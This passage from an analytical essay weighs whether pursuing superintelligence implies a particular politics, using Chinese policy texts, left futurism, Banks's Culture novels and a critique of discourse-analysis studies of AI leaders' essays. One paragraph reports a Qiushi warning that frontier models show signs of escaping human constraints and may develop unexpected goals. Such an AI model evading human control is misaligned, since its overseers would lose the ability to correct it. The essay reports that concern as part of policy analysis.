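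The novelist Will Self (2026) doubts that there is a common ideology, writing in *The Machine No Longer Needs a Master* that "convergence is not cohesion". He describes a chain of events in which everyone responds to a local incentive and nobody has to want the result. In his account, AI companies use more energy because their competitors do, and governments subsidise them for fear of falling behind other countries. Fossil-fuel companies sell them the energy, the climate gets worse, more people migrate, and nationalists win votes by promising to keep migrants out. The new border controls then need more computers.

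Self's explanation, competition, is simpler than a shared belief in the apocalypse, and it would also apply to liberal executives. But it doesn't explain everything. Campaigning for the AfD did nothing obvious to help Musk build a better model, and Thiel didn't need Yarvin to make money from software.

The far right is also divided about superintelligence itself. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and a leading nationalist, signed a statement in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The Institute for Family Studies, which joined September's letter to the Senate, is also conservative. Bannon would be unlikely to oppose superintelligence if it plainly served the nationalist right. Taylor concedes some of this in *Astra Taylor on Big Tech, Fascism and Reclaiming Democratic Power* (Taylor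 and desikan, 2026), where she calls the far right "a fractious movement".

### Liberal builders and machinery for any government

Some of the most important builders hold liberal views, at least in public. Toscano counts Amodei among the technology industry's "putatively more liberal wing", but cites his phrase "an eternal 1991" to accuse him of wanting permanent American imperial dominance. In that passage, Amodei hoped that democracies would have the upper hand over autocracies. A coalition led by Washington could certainly behave like an empire, but Amodei's stated aim is the opposite of Yarvin's.

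Altman is harder to place politically. In 2016 he wrote that Trump's campaign would chill anyone who knew the history of Germany in the 1930s. In January 2025 he stood beside Trump at the White House to announce a huge data-centre project, and said watching the president more carefully had changed his view of him. Andreessen backed Hillary Clinton in 2016. According to Liberal Currents, one reason he gave for supporting the Republicans in 2024 was that Biden was hostile to AI. AI seems to have influenced Andreessen's politics at least as much as the other way round.

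Karp also changed his tone after the Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026. According to Toscano, Karp told Politico that he had been a Democrat all his life and that Palantir's products were "essentially progressive". Companies that depend on government contracts have good reason to befriend whoever wins. This motive counts against a special bond with the far right, but it isn't very reassuring, because a company willing to work for any government would also work for a fascist one.

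Toscano himself warns against blaming everything on the current far right. He says many, perhaps most, of the instruments it now uses existed before it took power, and that liberal and conservative governments both helped create them. Palantir won the contract for the immigration officers' system in 2014, when Barack Obama was president. Tom Homan, who now runs Trump's deportation campaign, was a senior immigration official under Obama. These facts fit Toscano's broader theory that liberalism and fascism have long been "profoundly entangled", as an essay on Autonomies puts it. But one can accept the facts without the theory, since a government may set up a database to catch smugglers and a later one may use it to round up families.

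Toscano's example is weaker as evidence about superintelligence, because Palantir's software connects databases and would help deport people even if nobody ever built AGI. A critic who extends his argument to superintelligence has to show what much more capable machines would add.

Superintelligence projects could serve a far-right government by supplying labour for surveillance. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for roughly 16 million people, or one for every 180. At that rate, the United States would need about 1.9 million officers. Recruiting that many would be hard, and some would leak secrets or refuse orders. An AI system that could read every message and pick out likely dissidents would need electricity and a small staff. Amodei warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* that governments could use AI to detect disloyalty and stamp it out before it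 spreads.

This danger would remain even if every chief executive were a liberal, so it is closer to a structural tie than anything in Thiel's essays. But it ties superintelligence projects to repression in general rather than to the far right in particular. A communist government could use the same system, and so could an elected government that had stopped tolerating opposition.

A supplier can try to refuse some government uses of its models. Anthropic has provided its models to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir since 2024. In February 2026 it would not let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic's refusal is good evidence against the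 idea that everyone who builds superintelligence serves the far right. But if a government can switch suppliers that quickly, it needs only one company to agree to its terms.

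## The view that these futures fit many kinds of politics

A machine that would work for any government is frightening when a bad government might come to power. Some writers on the left draw a more hopeful conclusion from this. They argue that people who dislike the machines' present owners can replace those owners and keep the machines, which would work equally well for others.

### Same machines, different owners

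Hughes and Sennesh, who object to the TESCREAL label, want a *left futurism* that would pursue advanced technology for egalitarian or socialist ends. On Bungacast they contrasted an alternative futurism with a "bourgeois" one. Hughes had already set out much of a programme in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He supports almost everything transhumanists hope for, including treatments that make healthy people cleverer or help them live longer, but he wants governments to check that the treatments are safe and make sure everyone can get them. A libertarian transhumanist would leave both jobs to the market, which would make a low-paid worker such as a cleaner much less likely to get the same treatments.

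Srnicek and Williams care more about who directs technology. In *Inventing the Future*, they complain that the left has retreated into small, local protests and given up on large-scale planning. They want a movement that can take over technologies built for profit and use them for other purposes. One of their examples is the Lucas Plan. In 1976, workers facing job cuts at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of military aircraft parts, listed about 150 other products they could make with their skills and equipment, including kidney dialysis machines and wind turbines. The factories could have made either kind of product, but the choice belonged to the owners, and management rejected the plan.

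In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), the British journalist Aaron Bastani predicts that automation, solar power, gene editing, lab-grown meat and asteroid mining will make most goods extremely cheap. He thinks companies would respond by using patents and monopolies to keep prices up. He proposes that councils buy from local worker-owned firms, that public banks lend to those firms, and that the state provide free housing, transport, education and healthcare to everyone. He prefers free services to a basic income, because people with a basic income would still have to buy what they need from private sellers. Altman's dividend would have given people shares in existing companies, whereas Bastani wants more firms to be owned by their workers.

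None of these writers' proposals depends on superintelligence. Bastani's requires only machines that can do most routine jobs, and the free services he proposes could begin now. These writers therefore make a good case that abundance is compatible with socialism, but they say much less about who could control a machine more intelligent than the people in charge of it.

Others have claimed that the future makes the left and the right obsolete. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* describes how the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, proposed an "up-wing" politics in 1973 to replace both. This is a different and worse claim than the view that these futures fit many kinds of politics, because people would still have to choose among those kinds. Being "up-wing" doesn't settle who would own an asteroid mine, for example.

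### What a comparison can test

If pursuing superintelligence required a particular politics, no one with the opposite politics would pursue it. One clear counterexample would refute the claim that it does, though the two might still tend to go together.

A counterexample has to share the aim, not just the vocabulary, and it has to lack the political feature that the critic says the aim depends on. If a critic says the aim depends on private ownership, a private company in a dictatorship doesn't refute the claim, because the company is still privately owned.

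Another problem, which Francis Galton pointed out in the 1880s, is that two societies with the same custom may not be independent cases, because one may have copied the other. Chinese researchers read American papers, so their interest in AGI doesn't show that every industrial society would come up with the idea on its own. But it still shows that people can adopt the idea under a different political system, which is what matters for whether these futures fit many kinds of politics.

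### Glushkov's network

In the early 1960s Viktor Glushkov, who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed a national computer network to manage the Soviet economy. It became known by its Russian initials, OGAS. The historian Benjamin Peters describes the design in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016). A computer centre in Moscow would connect to up to 200 centres in other cities, which would connect to up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Managers would send in figures on stocks and output over telephone lines, and planners would use them to decide who should produce what. Glushkov warned that if planning continued on paper, the number of planners would have to grow almost fortyfold by 1980, to include every adult in the country.

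Officials defeated the plan without having to reject its aims. When the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, considered it in 1970, the finance minister opposed it, and other agencies didn't want to lose control of their data. The Politburo approved a much smaller scheme, and ministries built separate systems that often couldn't exchange information. Peters notes the irony that socialist ministries competed with each other while government-funded American researchers cooperated on the network that led to the internet.

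OGAS is good evidence that people can hope for abundance through computing without wanting private ownership or free markets. Glushkov even speculated, as transhumanists do, that a person's mind might live on in a computer. But OGAS was meant for tasks like matching steel orders to steel mills, not for outthinking people at everything, so it can't show that socialists would build superintelligence.

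### What China's government and laboratories want

China is a closer match, although much of the evidence that people quote concerns words or fears.

The word "superintelligence" has become almost useless as evidence of a speaker's goals. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Trump signed an order in September that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to define it. China's foreign ministry said it respected the change, as CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports. Using or accepting the new name doesn't mean that an agency or ministry has adopted a new goal. The economist Glen Weyl uses the word for what people do collectively, and he says in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*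 (2025) that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years.

The fear of losing control is a better match. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the warning on 27 November, so it was unlikely to be a mistake.

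jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. But the essay may express the journal's own view and not a change in policy. Some Chinese readers also take the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

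The *Qiushi* essay shows how little this fear determines which policies someone supports. Qing Yuan wants AI to stay under human control, with red lines, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down and wants to leave room for industry to experiment. Qing Yuan also complains that a few rich countries hold 87% of large models, and condemns export controls as an attempt to split the world's AI industry. Amodei has much the same fear but supports those controls.

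Chinese scientists disagree among themselves too. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, interviewed in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), calls AGI a tool but thinks superintelligence would be more like a living thing, with thoughts that people might not understand. He says it is "better to slow down a bit". He hopes such a system could develop empathy and a moral sense of its own, because rules imposed from outside may not constrain it. A safety researcher in California could have said most of this, apart from his references to China's diplomatic initiatives.

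The evidence about aims is strongest for companies and laboratories. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in 2025 that AGI was only the beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence that could improve itself. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, wants its next model to train itself completely, according to jacquesthibs, who still has the impression that most Chinese AI companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Thompson (2026) notes in *How China Thinks About AI* that several American experts insisted for years that China didn't take even AGI seriously. Some of the discussion is borrowed, such as ShanghaiTech's *从 AGI 到 ASI* (2026), a university review of possible routes from AGI to superintelligence that is based on research by DeepMind.

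Alibaba's example shows that the aim doesn't require American politics, but not that it can be pursued without private capital, because Alibaba is a private company with shareholders. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, set up in 2020 with government support, is better evidence that public institutions can pursue AGI too. Its director, Zhu Songchun, has asked the state to give AGI the priority it once gave to nuclear weapons and satellites. The leading Chinese models, however, come from companies.

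The party-state mostly describes AI as a means to growth. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, calls it first of all a human-made tool and a force that raises productivity. The *Qiushi* essay does not name superintelligence or propose building it. Officials who want better factories could still end up with superintelligence if it turns out to be the best way to get them, but that would be a prediction about the results of their policy rather than a description of their aims.

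### A socialist utopia with billionaire admirers

Iain M. Banks, a Scottish socialist who died in 2013, set most of his science fiction in the Culture, a civilisation without money, poverty or compulsory work. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its starships and artificial worlds. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, list several technology executives as surprising admirers of Banks. Musk has called himself a "utopian anarchist" of the kind Banks described, Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his book club, and Bezos calls Banks a huge personal favourite. Hassabis has called the series the best picture of life after AGI. Boucher and McAvan also include Altman, but the only evidence they give is that commentators compare OpenAI's vision with the Culture.

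Boucher and McAvan, two literary scholars at Deakin University in Australia, think the billionaires' attraction to Banks's Culture novels goes deeper than the simplest explanation, which is that they like the spaceships and ignore the socialism. The people building AI face the problem that it may put many people out of work soon, while the promised abundance comes later. The novels depict that abundance vividly and make it look benevolent. The Culture also has a secret service, Special Circumstances, which lies, sabotages and sometimes kills to make other civilisations less cruel. A reader who misses Banks's irony can conclude that clever people are allowed to do harm now if paradise follows. Boucher and McAvan compare this to the "state of exception" described by the German jurist Carl Schmitt, in which a ruler suspends the law to save the state. They also think the novels make it seem natural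 for machines to govern without politics.

They don't say Banks intended any of this. They call the novels ambivalent and say the billionaires misread them. But they also think the books lend themselves to misuse, because Banks treats digital minds as equal or superior to people.

The charge that the Culture has no politics is too strong. Those who make it quote Banks's essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), where he describes humans' status as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". But Banks is talking there about life aboard starships, which don't need a human crew. He also writes in the essay that the Culture decides political questions by referendum, that anyone can propose a ballot, and that "all citizens have one vote". It is fair to ask how much those votes matter when the Minds understand everything better than the voters do, but Banks still gave his citizens more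 formal power over their machines than any AI company has offered its users.

The case against Special Circumstances is much better. In *The Player of Games*, a drone blackmails a Culture citizen named Gurgeh into travelling to the Empire of Azad, where people win high office by playing an enormously complicated game. He plays so well that the empire collapses, and he learns only afterwards that the Minds were using him to bring it down. They did this without asking him or the people of Azad, though Azad is a vicious place and many readers will be glad to see it fall.

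Banks also shows such plans going wrong. In *Look to Windward*, the Culture secretly interferes in another society to end its caste system and sets off a civil war that kills billions. Boucher and McAvan quote this novel on boredom and on the godlike Minds but leave out the war, which is the best evidence that Banks didn't think good ends excused everything. He holds the Culture responsible for the war but doesn't show it reforming. At the end of the book, a Culture assassin tortures and kills some of the people who planned a revenge attack.

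So the novels contain the excuse that Boucher and McAvan describe, and strong reasons to distrust it. Whether technology leaders use it is a separate question, and Amodei is the most useful example because he discusses *The Player of Games* at some length in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He says Gurgeh's victory shows that the Culture's values can win even in a game designed by a ruthless society, and he thinks they win because many small, decent choices bring people together. He doesn't mention the blackmail, which makes his Culture nicer than Banks's but also means he isn't using its dirty tricks as an excuse.

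The evidence about Musk is mainly the name of his family office, Excession. It comes from a novel in which a mysterious object visits the Culture and judges it unready for contact with something greater. Boucher and McAvan infer that Musk sees himself as that superior intelligence, manipulating Trump and the machines towards a goal only he can see. A company name is weak evidence for this, and their argument would be much stronger if they had found an executive who cited the Culture to defend a secret or undemocratic decision.

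### Who holds the machines in the meantime

Critics can accept that the same machines might serve socialists and still think this matters little, because the machines' owners decide how they are used. Boucher and McAvan accuse Bastani of treating AI as if a later struggle could simply capture its benefits, whoever had built it. They quote the philosopher Joonas Martikainen, who fears that luxury communism would produce "a centrally ruled world completely focused on private enjoyment of luxury".

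This is partly unfair to Bastani, who wants to start changing ownership now. But the order of events is a problem for left futurists, because workers can't strike for a share in the machines once the machines have replaced them. The workers at Lucas Aerospace lost even though they still had unions and scarce skills. Srnicek seems to have moved towards the critics. According to Boucher and McAvan, he recognises in *Silicon Empires* (2025) that big technology companies now control the direction of development.

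Left futurists can point out that people outside AI companies can already run some of the models themselves. Zhou Li describes three leading Chinese models, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download and run without paying for a licence. A cooperative could use one now if it could afford the computers. Zhou presents open release as a Chinese alternative to closed American models, but also mentions that Meta published an open version of its strongest model in August 2026, so open release evidently isn't limited to one political system.

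The other reply is that these futures do share a political commitment. Soviet planners, the Chinese Communist Party and Californian executives disagree about property, but all of them expect a small group of experts to run the system on everyone else's behalf. The table compares the main cases.

| | Who owns the machines? | Who directs them? |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes | Mixed | Elected governments, through regulators |
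| Bastani | Workers and the public | Voters, councils and workers |
| Glushkov | The state | Planners and ministries |
| China today | Companies and the state | Managers and scientists, under the Party |
| The Culture | Nobody in particular | Minds, with referendums |
| American laboratories | Mostly private investors | Executives, within the law |

Hughes's and Bastani's plans don't fit the pattern of rule by experts, but nobody has tried them. The other visions do fit it, but so do railways, hospitals and central banks, so rule by experts may come with any large technical system, not just the pursuit of superintelligence. Superintelligence would, however, make the experts unusually hard to check. People may not be able to tell whether a machine that plans better than any of them is planning for their benefit, as passengers can tell when trains are late.

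The closest thing to a democratic test took place in Chile. In 1971 the elected socialist government of Salvador Allende hired the British management theorist Stafford Beer to design Cybersyn, a network that would collect daily production figures from state-owned factories by telex. Beer wanted workers to help build the models of their own factories, but the historian Eden Medina found in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) that the engineers mostly talked to managers. The network did help the government keep supplies moving during a strike by truck owners in 1972, but a military coup ended the project the following year. The project ran for two years during an economic crisis, so it wasn't a fair test of whether workers could direct such a system, and no government has tried anything like it with modern AI.

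## Evidence from texts: what discourse analysis shows

No one can yet observe how a society with superintelligence is governed, so the evidence in this section comes from what today's AI builders publish. Several researchers have searched these texts for political commitments that the writers don't state. They mostly use *critical discourse analysis*, which examines how wording presents choices, agents and interests to infer which power relations a text supports.

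### From a sentence to a political commitment

The researcher chooses the texts, codes them by labelling sentences according to written rules, and then interprets the pattern. The labels might record who acts, how certain the writer sounds, whom "we" includes and which alternatives the writer leaves out.

Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is a short example of this. He explains the rise of AI by saying that "deep learning worked". Deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models, "got predictably better with scale", he writes, "and we dedicated increasing resources to it". He adds that "humanity discovered an algorithm" that could learn from any kind of data, in a passage VentureBeat quoted at the time.

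| Question | "Deep learning worked ... we dedicated increasing resources to it" | "Humanity discovered an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Deep learning, then "we" | Humanity |
| How certain is it? | A plain fact about the past | A plain fact about the past |
| Who is "we"? | OpenAI, the industry or everyone | Everyone, by implication |
| What is missing? | Who paid, who decided, what else the money could have bought | The researchers, their employers, who owns the result |

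Neither sentence mentions a company or investor. A critic might infer that Altman is presenting a private investment as a joint human project, which makes readers less likely to ask who will own the result. If he had written that OpenAI, Google and their investors dedicated increasing resources to deep learning, the history he describes would be much the same, but more readers would wonder what the investors expected in return.

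The inference is reasonable but far from certain. Americans say "we landed on the Moon" without having helped, and people say that humanity discovered fire. Elsewhere, Altman has asked for superintelligence not to be too concentrated in any one company, which someone who coded only these two sentences would miss.

### What the studies found

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 read visions of AI in roughly this way. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) scores the writing of technology leaders for excessive trust in technology. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares *The Intelligence Age* with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, and Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three manifestos. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) covers a wider range of commentators. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces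 Gonçalves, 2025) examines how vague promises keep investors interested. None of the five studies reports testing whether independent coders agreed.

| Study | Texts | How the researchers chose them | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez-Urbina | 14 | Two each from the seven of 19 leaders who had written most, by set rules | Leaders differ widely, but most lean towards the doctrine |
| Barkett | 2 | Same genre, weeks apart, rival companies | Both essays make AGI seem inevitable and its builders necessary |
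| Oldenburg and Papyshev | 3 | One prominent manifesto from each camp | All three treat the future as largely fixed unless their side acts |
| Garibay-Petersen and colleagues | 31 | Widely reported texts: 13 enthusiastic, 10 catastrophist, 5 critical, 3 mixed | Talk of "humanity" and urgency leaves less room for democratic choice |
| Belsunces Gonçalves | Not stated | Not stated | Nine kinds of uncertainty sustain the hype |

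Pérez-Urbina's procedure is the most explicit. He started with 32 book chapters, opinion pieces and blog posts of at least 750 words, published since 2017, and narrowed them to 14. He then labelled individual sentences. His own example, "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind", gets one label for a utopian future and another for treating technology as the driver of progress. He counts labels per 1,000 words and gives double weight to those he considers central. If a 2,000-word text has six sentences with a central label and four with a lesser one, it scores 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. Replies to concerns about AI can add points, and sentences that go against the doctrine subtract some.

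The scores vary a lot. Both of Andreessen's texts are strongly and one-sidedly in favour of the doctrine, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy strongly oppose it. This is useful evidence against treating Silicon Valley as if everyone there held the same view. But the score measures faith in technology and gives little information about who a writer thinks should own it. Bastani's forecast of automated luxury for everyone would get some of the same labels as Andreessen's manifesto, although Bastani wants workers to own many of the firms.

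Pérez-Urbina also finds that enthusiasm grew after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one, but if scores were equally likely to rise or fall, five or more would rise about 23% of the time. He adds that four of the five texts that did most to marginalise concerns about AI came out after the launch. But so did ten of the 14 texts in the collection, so five texts drawn at random would include about 3.6 from that period on average. Sundar Pichai of Google did go from asking for regulation in 2020 to warning in 2025 that policy shouldn't stymie innovation. The trend may be real, but two texts per person are too few to establish it.

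Barkett makes the strongest claim about inevitability. He argues that Altman's phrase "the path to the Intelligence Age" implies a destination that exists whether or not anyone chooses to go there. But in the same sentence Altman says the path is paved with "compute, energy, and human will", the last of which people can withhold. Barkett also quotes "deep learning worked" as a sign that Altman hides human choices, but leaves out the longer version, in which "we" supplied the resources. He says Altman concedes risk only once, in a sentence about "high-stakes challenges", but the essay also warns of wars over scarce AI, as heise online reported.

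Barkett argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have different cultures and good reasons to sound different, so if their leaders write in the same way, their shared position in the industry must be part of the cause. He lists four habits that the two essays share: both writers reject the role of prophet but then take it on, describe AGI as the next stage of history, admit risks without letting them alter their conclusions, and make their companies seem indispensable without discussing them as businesses.

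Some of these habits are very hard for a writer to avoid. Amodei explains at length that he dislikes grandiose talk, which Barkett counts as disowning the role of prophet. Altman doesn't, so Barkett counts his sentence about risk instead. Barkett does propose a fair test, which is whether an admission narrows the claims that follow it. He thinks Amodei's opening fails this test, but Amodei's later list of things that intelligence can't speed up, such as cell growth, does narrow his predictions.

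Garibay-Petersen and colleagues are interested in who counts as "humanity". When Andreessen says AI will save the world, or a campaign group promises humanity a flourishing future, such language hides the fact that some people will lose their jobs and others will get rich. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues argue that people who can't see these divisions find it harder to organise around them. This is a good point about promises of prosperity, but it works less well for the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, which they also cite, because extinction would happen to everyone.

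They also checked the texts against research on what AI could do, and concluded that confident timelines lacked a solid technical basis. This judgement has held up poorly. It relied on studies of GPT-4's trouble with arithmetic and with problems unlike its training data, but models have since found previously unknown weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. A reader who accepted the judgement in 2025 would have dismissed some warnings as rhetoric, and those warnings now look sensible.

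Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promises about AGI lie so far in the future that they are almost impossible to check. But several of his own examples are easy to check, including a 2011 estimate by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and Amodei's statement that it could come as early as 2026. He is right that the lack of an agreed definition lets people declare success or failure as they please. But he treats disagreement over dates as part of a strategy, when honest forecasters would also disagree on such a hard question.

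### Would another reader agree?

A second coder might have caught some of these problems. Belsunces Gonçalves, for instance, uses "cyberlibertarians" to mean people who see democratic governments as obstacles to innovation. He applies the term to Geoffrey Hinton, the scientist who left Google to warn about AI, and to Yudkowsky, even though Yudkowsky wants governments to shut AI development down.

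Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa. Suppose two people read the same 100 sentences and mark the ones that present AI as inevitable.

| | B marks the sentence | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A marks the sentence | 20 | 5 |
| A doesn't | 10 | 65 |

They agree on 85 sentences, the 20 that both marked and the 65 that neither did. But they would often agree even if they marked sentences at random. A marked 25% of them and B marked 30%, so by chance both would mark 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% and both would skip 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5%. That makes 60% agreement from luck alone. Kappa is the share of the remaining 40% that they achieved:

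$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.625$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (2025) treats values between 0.60 and 0.80 as satisfactory, so the agreement between these two coders would just qualify.

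Kappa can mislead when a label is rare. If two coders each mark four sentences out of 100 and have two in common, they agree on 96 sentences, but kappa is only 0.48. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a study of conversations with a chatbot, therefore also reports a version of kappa that corrects for rarity, which would be 0.92 here. The same problem affects studies of AI visions. Pérez-Urbina found that leaders hardly ever contradict the core of the doctrine outright, so the reliability of the labels that would count most against his thesis is the hardest to measure.

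Coders also agree less when a label calls for more interpretation. In *ChatGPT for President!*, two researchers looked for wording that takes something for granted, such as "stop wasting money", which assumes that someone is wasting it. They agreed considerably more on the type of wording than on its purpose. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) used a label that combined four judgements. A second AI coder confirmed only 19 of the 50 cases the first had found, and kappa was 0.37. Barkett and Pérez-Urbina's labels "implicit indispensability" and "magical power" look at least as hard to apply consistently.

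Pérez-Urbina and Barkett both analysed *Machines of Loving Grace* and came to nearly opposite conclusions about inevitability. Pérez-Urbina classed it as "benign techno-optimism", partly because such writing challenges the idea that technology inevitably brings progress. Barkett used it as a leading example of how the builders make AGI's arrival seem inevitable. They followed different rules, so their agreement can't be measured with a kappa. Still, two careful readers disagreed this much about one essay, so a single reader's verdict on any of the others deserves some caution.

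The readers also differ over how to treat hedges. Altman wrote only that "it is possible" we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days, as Morris quoted him. A coder who follows the literal wording would record uncertainty. Pérez-Urbina notices similar hedges elsewhere in the essay, such as "can" and "may", but argues that Altman's confident sentences make the possibilities look inevitable or very likely. Many people may well read them that way, but if "possible" can count as "inevitable", it is hard to see what Altman could have written to get a different label.

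Adding a second coder to studies this small would take little extra work. For *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), a study of how students argue, two trained people each coded all 3,160 utterances and reached an overall kappa of 0.784. Coding Barkett's two essays would take an afternoon. High agreement wouldn't prove the coders right, however, since two people who both dislike Silicon Valley could agree on every sentence and make the same mistake.

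### Compared with what?

Andreessen's manifesto appears in four of the five studies. It is an obvious choice, but it became famous partly because it is extreme, so it may not be representative. Pérez-Urbina's rules for choosing texts reduce this problem but don't remove it, because they favour people who write a lot. His list of 19 leaders included Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, but neither made the final selection, and Musk had published nothing long enough to qualify. Belsunces Gonçalves gives no rule for choosing his texts and says ChatGPT helped him find some of them, so another researcher couldn't repeat the selection.

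A bigger weakness is the lack of control texts from people with other aims or politics. Pérez-Urbina found that ten of his 14 texts combine a utopian future with technology as the engine of progress. We can't tell whether this is peculiar to AI leaders without knowing how often it happens in, for example, manifestos for solar power.

He also found that 13 of the 14 texts admit a risk and then manage, justify or resolve it in a way that favours technology. He calls one common version, in which the writer offers a technical fix, "particularly insidious". But a public-health leaflet about measles does the same thing when it describes the danger and then recommends a vaccine, which is the right answer.

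Older political writing shows how much control texts could change the findings of discourse analysis. In *The Communist Manifesto*, Marx and Engels call the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the proletariat "equally inevitable". The Declaration of Alma-Ata, adopted by an international health conference in 1978, promised an acceptable level of health for "all the people of the world" by 2000. Claiming inevitability or speaking for all humanity therefore isn't enough to identify a text as the work of owners or a company.

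Union texts and builders' texts might still differ in other ways, such as whether "we" has an opponent. When trade unionists sing that "we" can build a new world from the ashes of the old, they mean workers and not employers. In Altman's essay, "we" has no opponent. If union texts regularly named their opponents and builders' texts regularly didn't, that would be evidence for Garibay-Petersen and colleagues' argument about "humanity".

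Two of the studies include texts from critics of the industry, and some of these features appear there too, which casts doubt on treating them as signs of the builders' politics. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues found that critics also demand urgent action, though about present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined what future each manifesto describes, who wins and loses, where technology fits into history, and how much people can still decide. On the last question, they found determinism in every manifesto, even the one from Gebru's institute, which predicts that AI will entrench inequality unless communities resist.

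That last reading uses the word too broadly. A warning that a house will burn down unless someone calls the fire brigade gives people a reason to call, and it implies that the fire can be stopped. If we count only claims that something will happen whatever people do, neither the text from Gebru's institute nor the one from Yudkowsky's qualifies, since both are appeals to change the outcome.

National AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany also present AI as an inevitable and disruptive force, according to research by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, which Oldenburg and Papyshev cite. This could mean that Silicon Valley's story has spread to governments, or that officials in any country write this way when they want funding.

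The differences that do follow party lines, such as Andreessen's enthusiasm for markets, are mostly ones the writers state openly, so readers don't need discourse analysis to find them. The method would be most valuable for finding hidden commitments, but its evidence for those is weakest.

### From the page to the company

Coding a text, even perfectly, does not establish what its author intended. The wording of *The Intelligence Age*, for example, is consistent with several possible reasons Siegler raised in *An AI Call to Arms* for why Altman published it when he did, including to close a funding round, to soften the reaction to that round, to reflect on a new model, to coin a phrase, or because he had some time on his hands.

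Most of the researchers are careful about inferring intent. Barkett says the gap between Amodei's modest opening and his grand predictions isn't evidence of bad faith, and Pérez-Urbina allows that people may hold the doctrine without knowing it. Belsunces Gonçalves goes further, writing that the ambiguity about AGI's economic value "is no accident". To show that, he would need private evidence, such as drafts or emails. Such evidence sometimes exists. In 2024 OpenAI published a 2016 email in which its co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the "open" in the company's name meant sharing the benefits of AI, and that it was fine not to share the science.

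Companies' conduct can also differ from their leaders' words in either direction. Amodei's 2023 remarks were the most sceptical of technology in Pérez-Urbina's collection. Since then his company has refused the Pentagon's terms, which did it some harm, but has also reportedly circulated a draft law weaker than the rules he asks for in public. Pérez-Urbina says readers should check what leaders write against their companies' products, lobbying, labour practices and investments, but he studied only the texts.

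None of the five studies shows how the texts affect readers. Barkett says he analysed how the essays work, not whether anyone believes them. A critic's claim that an essay "forecloses" other futures is therefore a hypothesis about readers that these studies did not test.

### A better study

A study that met these objections would start with every public text of a certain length from the leading companies over several years, not just the famous ones. It would also include interview transcripts, so that Musk and Hassabis weren't missing, and control texts of the same kind and period from unions, health agencies, left futurists and executives in other industries. The researchers would publish their labels and predictions before they started. One prediction might be that AI executives leave out who owns the technology more often than drug-company executives do.

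The coders should have different politics and shouldn't know who wrote what. Hiding the author of *The Intelligence Age* would be difficult, but the researchers could remove names and shuffle paragraphs from different texts. They would report kappa for each label and drop any label on which left-wing and right-wing coders couldn't agree.

AI could then make the study much larger. In the procedure that *TACT* (2026) describes, three AI models from different families code every passage independently. An "adversary" criticises each model's choices, the model answers and revises them, and a later stage combines the three sets of decisions into one result. People code a separate sample without seeing that result, and the researchers compare the two. This human check is essential because the models may share blind spots. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) found reasonable agreement among AI coders,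 with an average kappa of 0.63, and still recommended independent human coding for a full study. Human coding would be even more important here because the models would be judging the companies that built them.

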